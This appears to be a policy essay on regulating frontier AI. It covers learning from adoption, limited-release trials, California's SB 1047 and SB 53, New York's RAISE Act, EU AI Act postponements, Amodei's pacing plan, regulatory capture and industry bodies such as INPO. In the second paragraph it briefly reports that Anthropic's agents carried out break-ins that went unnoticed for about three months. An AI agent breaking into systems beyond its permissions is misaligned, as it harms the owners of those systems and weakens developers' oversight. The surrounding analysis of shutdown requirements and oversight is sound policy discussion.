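In an invented example with no discounting, a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 28 percent chance that it is harmful and also does 4 in harm each period. Using it everywhere in the first period loses 0.12 on average, so a cautious regulator who ignored learning would ban it. But full use reveals whether the technology is harmful, so everyone stops after the first period if it is and gains another 1 if it isn't. That second-period gain is worth 0.72 on average, which brings the total to 0.60, so the regulator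 should allow the technology everywhere from the start.

If people can't stop using it, the same decision loses 0.24. The best policy is then to allow it in about 43 percent of the economy at first, and everywhere if no harm appears. But this gains only 0.03 on average, because the part of the economy that adopted it first is stuck with any harm. Gans's case for speed therefore depends largely on people being able to stop. It also depends on someone noticing the harm, and Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest of its agents' break-ins.

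A person could accept Gans's whole argument against delaying AI and still want the law to require logs and a working way to withdraw a model. Gans favours some investments of this kind and compares them to insurance. But he adds that protection against harm also reduces the value of discovering it early. In his model, when adoption is reversible and people learn by using the technology, better protection weakens the case for rushing to use it, though it still limits the damage if the technology turns out to be harmful.

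Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a middle course. A regulator first decides whether a new system is safe enough for general release. If not, the developer may offer it only to a limited number of users. The regulator then reviews the results and either approves the system or orders its withdrawal. The number of test users depends on how much the regulator expects to learn from them and how much harm they might do to other people.

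This would be unnecessary if liability worked perfectly. Guerreiro and colleagues argue that it fails when developers are more optimistic than everyone else. Suppose a system would earn its developer 50 but do 1,000 in harm if it proved dangerous. The regulator puts the chance of that at 10 percent, and the developer sincerely puts it at 1 percent. Even if the developer knew it would have to pay for all the harm and could afford to, it would expect to pay only 10, so it would release the system. The regulator would expect harm of 100, twice the profit. A tax adjusted for the developer's optimism could fix this, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less, whereas a limit on users works whatever the developer believes.

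In an earlier version of the work, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) concluded instead that regulatory approval was not enough by itself, and that the best practical policy combined compulsory testing with liability. One reason for the difference is that developers in the earlier model choose how novel to make a system, while in the main 2026 model they have already designed it. Fear of paying damages influences how novel a system developers choose to build more than a regulator who only approves or rejects finished products does. Legislators who worry about what companies will build next therefore have reason to keep liability as well as testing.

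Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a real example of limited release. Under the project, Anthropic offered its Mythos model to a restricted group in April 2026 without being required to. But the unauthorised access to Mythos through a contractor shows that a trial stays limited only if the developer's controls work. Even under a policy of learning from experience, the developer has to protect the weights and control access before the trial starts if the regulator expects to be able to withdraw the system afterwards.

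Small trials also miss rare harms. If one user in a million would try to make a weapon, a trial with 10,000 users has about a 1 percent chance of including such a person. Developers already hire experts to act as attackers, but these experts can't show how many real attackers there will be.

Somebody in government also has to judge the results. Winter and Bullock want governments to build that ability now and to put off most detailed rules until they know more. They point to a US proposal to make developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests and security measures. They say it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the plan after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

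In the worked example, better information can change the decision. Suppose that spending 1 on experts and reporting raises the chance of specifying the right safeguard from 50 to 75 percent. Early action then costs 15.5 (1 for the preparation, 10 for the capacity and 4.5 for the remaining risk of a mistake), compared with 18 for waiting. The preparation would be worth up to 3.5. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should be willing to spend far more, almost without limit, because they think AI may change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Someone who expects less from AI could still accept the cheaper version of their plan, which takes only five emails every few months to learn what to require.

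## How an early requirement can be written

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required a few AI developers to build safety capabilities before training their next models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a law that mainly requires much the same companies to provide information. New York and the European Union made some different choices on the same design questions.

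### An off switch before training

Senate Bill 1047, which was vetoed, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a way to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model it controlled. The developer would also have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and hire an outside auditor every year. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage.

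SB 1047's shutdown clause would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, and left them to decide when to do it. Legislators can write such a clause without knowing which danger will arise, but they can still require the wrong ability. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone the same evening, though no law had required it to be able to. It had no way to cut off only some users, and SB 1047 would not have required one.

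The duty also covered only copies the developer controlled. Lawmakers narrowed it after companies that publish their models' weights objected that they could never recall a downloaded model. The change made it possible to comply with the bill, but it left out published and stolen models, which are the hardest to stop.

If a rule requires companies to build a safety feature but not to use it, the rule should also require them to test it, because an off switch that nobody has tried may not work. The EU's AI Act requires both the feature and its use in the case of logging. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to keep logs, and other articles require companies to keep the logs.

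In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and that smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. DeepSeek's cheap model soon provided some support for this objection. But meeting it would have meant covering smaller companies, which many of the bill's other opponents were trying to protect.

### Publishing a plan

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see from their internal use of their models. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December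 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended text dropped the ban.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations, or the Commission's decision |
| Smaller companies | No separate exemption | Main duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue | Main duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue | Covered |
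| Main duty | Shutdown ability, safety plan, yearly audit | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce risks, secure the model |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of training computing, 30 percent for repeat offences | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
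| Start | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes how SB 53 trusts developers, who hold most of the expertise, to choose their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check what the developers say. The law prescribes neither a design nor a result, and it is meant to produce the evidence that legislators will need for later rules. In the earlier worked example, legislators who were only half sure of the right safeguard did better by first spending a little to find out, and SB 53 attempts to do that.

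A developer can meet much of this duty by promising little. The fines are also small. A fine of one million dollars is 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company subject to the main duties, which is probably enough to make it publish a document but not to make it delay a profitable release.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the California and New York laws with a similar one in Illinois. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Anthropic supported several of these state laws, but its June paper, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". The two positions are compatible if transparency is only a first step. Singer and colleagues also expect California to need more, including better ways to evaluate models and enough information about serious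 incidents.

### Dates and thresholds

With a fixed date, companies know exactly when they must comply, but the danger may arrive sooner or not at all. A capability threshold takes effect when the danger appears, which is too late for anything that takes years to build. A law could use both, with a date for the slow parts of weight security, such as a site, a design and vetted staff, and a threshold for putting the rest into use.

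All four texts use the amount of computing in training as a stand-in for capability, because a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts but can't test the model until it exists. This measure becomes less accurate as training methods improve. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train could be matched two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is well below California's threshold and only just above Europe's.

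Cheaper computing causes the opposite problem, because a fixed threshold gradually covers companies that nobody meant to regulate. In October 2026 David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, made this complaint about a draft federal bill written by Anthropic. He said the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

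Someone therefore has to keep adjusting the computing threshold. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset it starting in 2027. Under SB 53, a state department recommends changes each year, but only the legislature can make them.

### Why Europe postponed its rules

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems mostly describe the results a system must achieve, such as being accurate and secure enough for its purpose. European standards bodies then write detailed technical standards, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. This approach let legislators avoid prescribing designs they might have got wrong, but it made the rules hard to follow until the standards existed.

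The standards were due in 2025 but were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the postponement partly to this delay, since lawmakers wanted companies to have standards and guidelines before the duties began. The amendment changed only some of the dates.

| Rule | Original date | Current date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
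| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Marking AI-generated content, systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| Marking AI-generated content, new systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | None |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a movable start date for the high-risk duties. They would have started a set time after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the dates now in the law. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but if the standards are late again, lawmakers will have to either amend the law again or leave companies with a rule they struggle to interpret.

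The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start. A company that had prepared for August spent its money more than a year early, much as General Motors did with airbags. Lawmakers also set no weaker interim duties, unlike the US government when it delayed its limits on car exhaust.

The same amendment also shows that legislators can move quickly when they ban something specific. It prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Neither ban depends on a technical standard. According to AKOS, Slovenia's regulator, both start on 2 December 2026, just over four months after the amendment took effect.

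The European Union had to pass a new law to change the dates for its high-risk AI rules. In the United States, NHTSA can propose on its own to move the deadline for its braking standard from 2029 to 2031. Easy postponement helps when a deadline proves impossible, but it also rewards companies that prepare slowly. The 1970 Clean Air Act compromised by allowing a single extension for companies that had tried in good faith to comply.

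### Systems already on the market

A company that sells a high-risk system before December 2027 doesn't have to meet the EU's high-risk rules until it significantly changes the system's design. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make the systems they use comply. Postponing the rules by 16 months therefore increased the number of systems that may never have to meet them, and gave companies a reason to launch before the deadline.

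The cost of retrofitting old cars justified exempting them from airbag rules. Cost is a weaker reason to exempt AI systems that a company can update with software, though retraining a model can still be expensive.

The EU's content-marking rule gives existing products more time to comply but doesn't exempt them permanently. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that systems launched on or after 2 August had to comply immediately, while older ones had until 2 December. Under the EU's separate rules for general-purpose models, developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. A short extension limits the cost of retrofitting old products while still requiring them to comply.

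### State laws and Congress

The state laws will last only if Congress doesn't override them. In an order signed in December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. A president can't repeal a state law by order, but Congress can override one, and several members have tried.

In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. In *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, Restrepo (2026) thought it could become the first comprehensive federal framework for the most capable models. By early December Congress had passed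 neither bill, so the state laws remained in effect.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. The bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

A single national rule would spare companies from following several slightly different ones. But if Congress gets the rule wrong and forbids states from adding to it, only Congress can correct the mistake. Congress could also learn from the results of the similar rules that California, New York and Illinois are trying.

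### Amodei's plan

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the most demanding plan yet from the head of a leading developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside each company, much as bank examiners do. The government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

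The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei wants to prevent a chain in which each model builds its successor faster than people can check the result. Antitrust law also discourages competitors from arranging this kind of delay among themselves.

The agency would need the evaluators to enforce the waiting period, because it can see when a company releases a model but not when the company's own researchers start using it. It would also have to define what counts as a "significantly" more capable model. If every small improvement counted, companies would always be waiting, but if only large ones did, a developer could avoid the wait by dividing one large improvement into five small ones.

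Amodei prefers to base the government's power to stop a model on capability thresholds rather than a cap on the computing that companies may use for research. Thresholds reward developers for improving their safeguards, because those that do can continue. They also rely heavily on tests, which Anthropic said in February often can't establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. Parekh calls the result close to a licence to train.

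*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) welcomes the wait but calls for a longer one. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle values from a very uncertain model, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait, which Lifland thinks would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up.

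Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Even a 90-day wait would do little for the slowest safeguards, such as guarded data centres. It would give testers time to find problems, but the developer would still need the means to fix them.

### Regulatory capture

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", where an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that it imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He thinks the plan can't work for the many small custom models that businesses are now building.

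His point about fixed costs is sound. If complying costs $20 million a year (an invented figure), that is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, 4 percent at $500 million and 40 percent at $50 million. The EU's rules for high-risk AI do impose fixed costs. The think tank CEPS, which helped estimate them for the European Commission in 2021, put the cost of setting up a quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000 for a company that had none. That is about a tenth to a sixth of revenue for a company earning €2 million a year. The AI Act gives small companies simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines but doesn't exempt them.

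Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, gives some evidence of how a new requirement affects competition. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers a week after enforcement began in 2018, and that the suppliers' market became 17 percent more concentrated. Google gained relative to its competitors. But the GDPR covers nearly every business that handles personal data, while frontier AI laws cover a handful of companies.

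Exemptions change which companies a rule burdens most. Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic studied how much of their wage bill US companies spend on complying with regulation. The share was highest for companies with around 500 employees and lower for smaller and larger ones. Many rules exempt the smallest companies, and the largest can spread fixed costs over more sales. If the same pattern holds for SB 53, the burden relative to size will be greatest for a developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue and very small for a startup. There seem to be no independent figures yet on the law's costs.

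So Sacks's charge is strong against a broad rule but weak against one with a high threshold. It also applies more to the approval requirement in Amodei's plan than to the wait. A startup that wants to train a frontier model would need approval from an agency that its largest competitors already know well, and this requirement could keep it out. The wait mostly burdens the leaders, because other companies have no frontier model to hold back.

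Exempting small developers has a drawback too. VandeHei and Allen report that safety advocates reply to Sacks that anyone can download some smaller models and customise them until few safeguards remain.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts Amodei for a different reason. He agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead may favor a slower race if the rules help it stay ahead.

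Companies can also capture a rule by making it too weak, and there is some evidence of that risk. When Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Developers know the technology best, so legislators will always be tempted to let them write the first draft.

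*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system. That would spare startups the fixed costs of approval, but a startup is also more likely to be unable to pay damages. Amodei wants both approval and liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a company should still be liable for harm it carelessly causes even if it has followed every rule. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. A company seeking protection from competitors and lawsuits would be unlikely to ask for either provision, though Amodei can't be sure that Congress will include them.

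### Putting the rule on the wrong company

Sacks's long tail of custom models raises the question of which company a rule should cover. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), since published in a scientific journal, describes the game discussed earlier between a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's AI model. The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to split the revenue, the developer invests in safety, and the specialist adds to it.

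In the simplest version, the product's revenue equals its level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two companies split the revenue equally, the formulas give these results.

| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
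| 0.49 from the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 from the developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49, so the developer adds no safety of its own. The specialist does almost twice as much work for almost no profit, and the product is slightly less safe than it would be with no rule. When the two split revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, though none above 0.5 can, and the worst of these lowers safety by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist backfires however the two divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

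The last row is also relevant to the charge of regulatory capture. Both companies earn a third more than they would with no rule, because each can rely on the other to do its part. As in the earlier two-company game, a company may sincerely want such a rule, and the public may benefit too.

The model has several limits. It assumes that customers pay more for a safer product and that companies always obey the rules. If customers couldn't see a safeguard and paid nothing for it, companies would supply very little of it voluntarily, so a weak rule would have little voluntary effort to reduce. The model also assumes that one company's effort can replace the other's, but a hospital's software supplier can't guard the developer's weights. The companies in the model don't consider harm to strangers. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the model doesn't evaluate any existing law or show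 whether legislators should use audits, taxes or liability.

A law meant to build safety capacity should put each duty on the company that can carry it out, and should not set a low minimum for specialists alone. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their duties on developers. The AI Act covers both developers and specialists, but its high-risk duties, which fall mostly on specialists, have now been postponed, while its duties on developers remain in place.

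### An industry body

Companies can also write and enforce their own rules. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within the year. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) cites INPO as having spread safety norms before regulators wrote them down.

INPO sends teams of engineers to inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The grades are confidential, but the heads of the utilities see them, so an executive with a poorly graded plant has to face the others. The operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums. In 1980 the typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the early 1990s it had fewer than two. Not all of the decline was due to INPO, because the federal regulator had also tightened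 its rules.

Pressure from colleagues had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its owner changed little. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its managers were failing, and the company's president soon resigned. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), concluded that INPO depended on the government regulator.

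| Condition | US nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one company's disaster on the others | The public could turn against every plant | Probably similar, but a competitor's failure can also win customers |
| Competition | Most were local monopolies | They race for customers, staff and investors |
| Regulator behind the body | Could close a plant | No US agency licenses models |
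| Membership | Every US operator joined | Foreign developers could stay out |
| Measures of safety | Unplanned shutdowns, radiation doses | Few that everyone accepts |

The lack of competition between utilities may have mattered most. A utility in Georgia lost nothing by telling one in Ohio how to avoid an accident, whereas an AI developer that describes a failure may reveal its research secrets. The small number of leading developers does favour an industry body, since a few executives can hold one another to account more easily than hundreds can.

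A body with government backing could make up for some of the missing conditions. Mark, on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes one modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public must join it, and a federal agency approves its rules. An AI version could require experts to attack every model before release. Each developer would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the supervising agency. Developers would fund the body, so it could pay far more than the government can.

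Mark accepts that developers might capture the proposed body, but argues that they already influence policy through lobbying that the public can't see. This defence is reasonable if the independent directors can outvote the companies and the agency can overrule both, but the proposal doesn't yet settle either point. Compulsory membership would also need an act of Congress, so such a body is a way to write a mandate and can't replace one.

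Leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 to police themselves. Two months later, VandeHei and Allen found no real enforcement. Like INPO's members, the developers have promised to let outsiders watch how they work, but no agency can yet close a developer's data centre the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed Peach Bottom.
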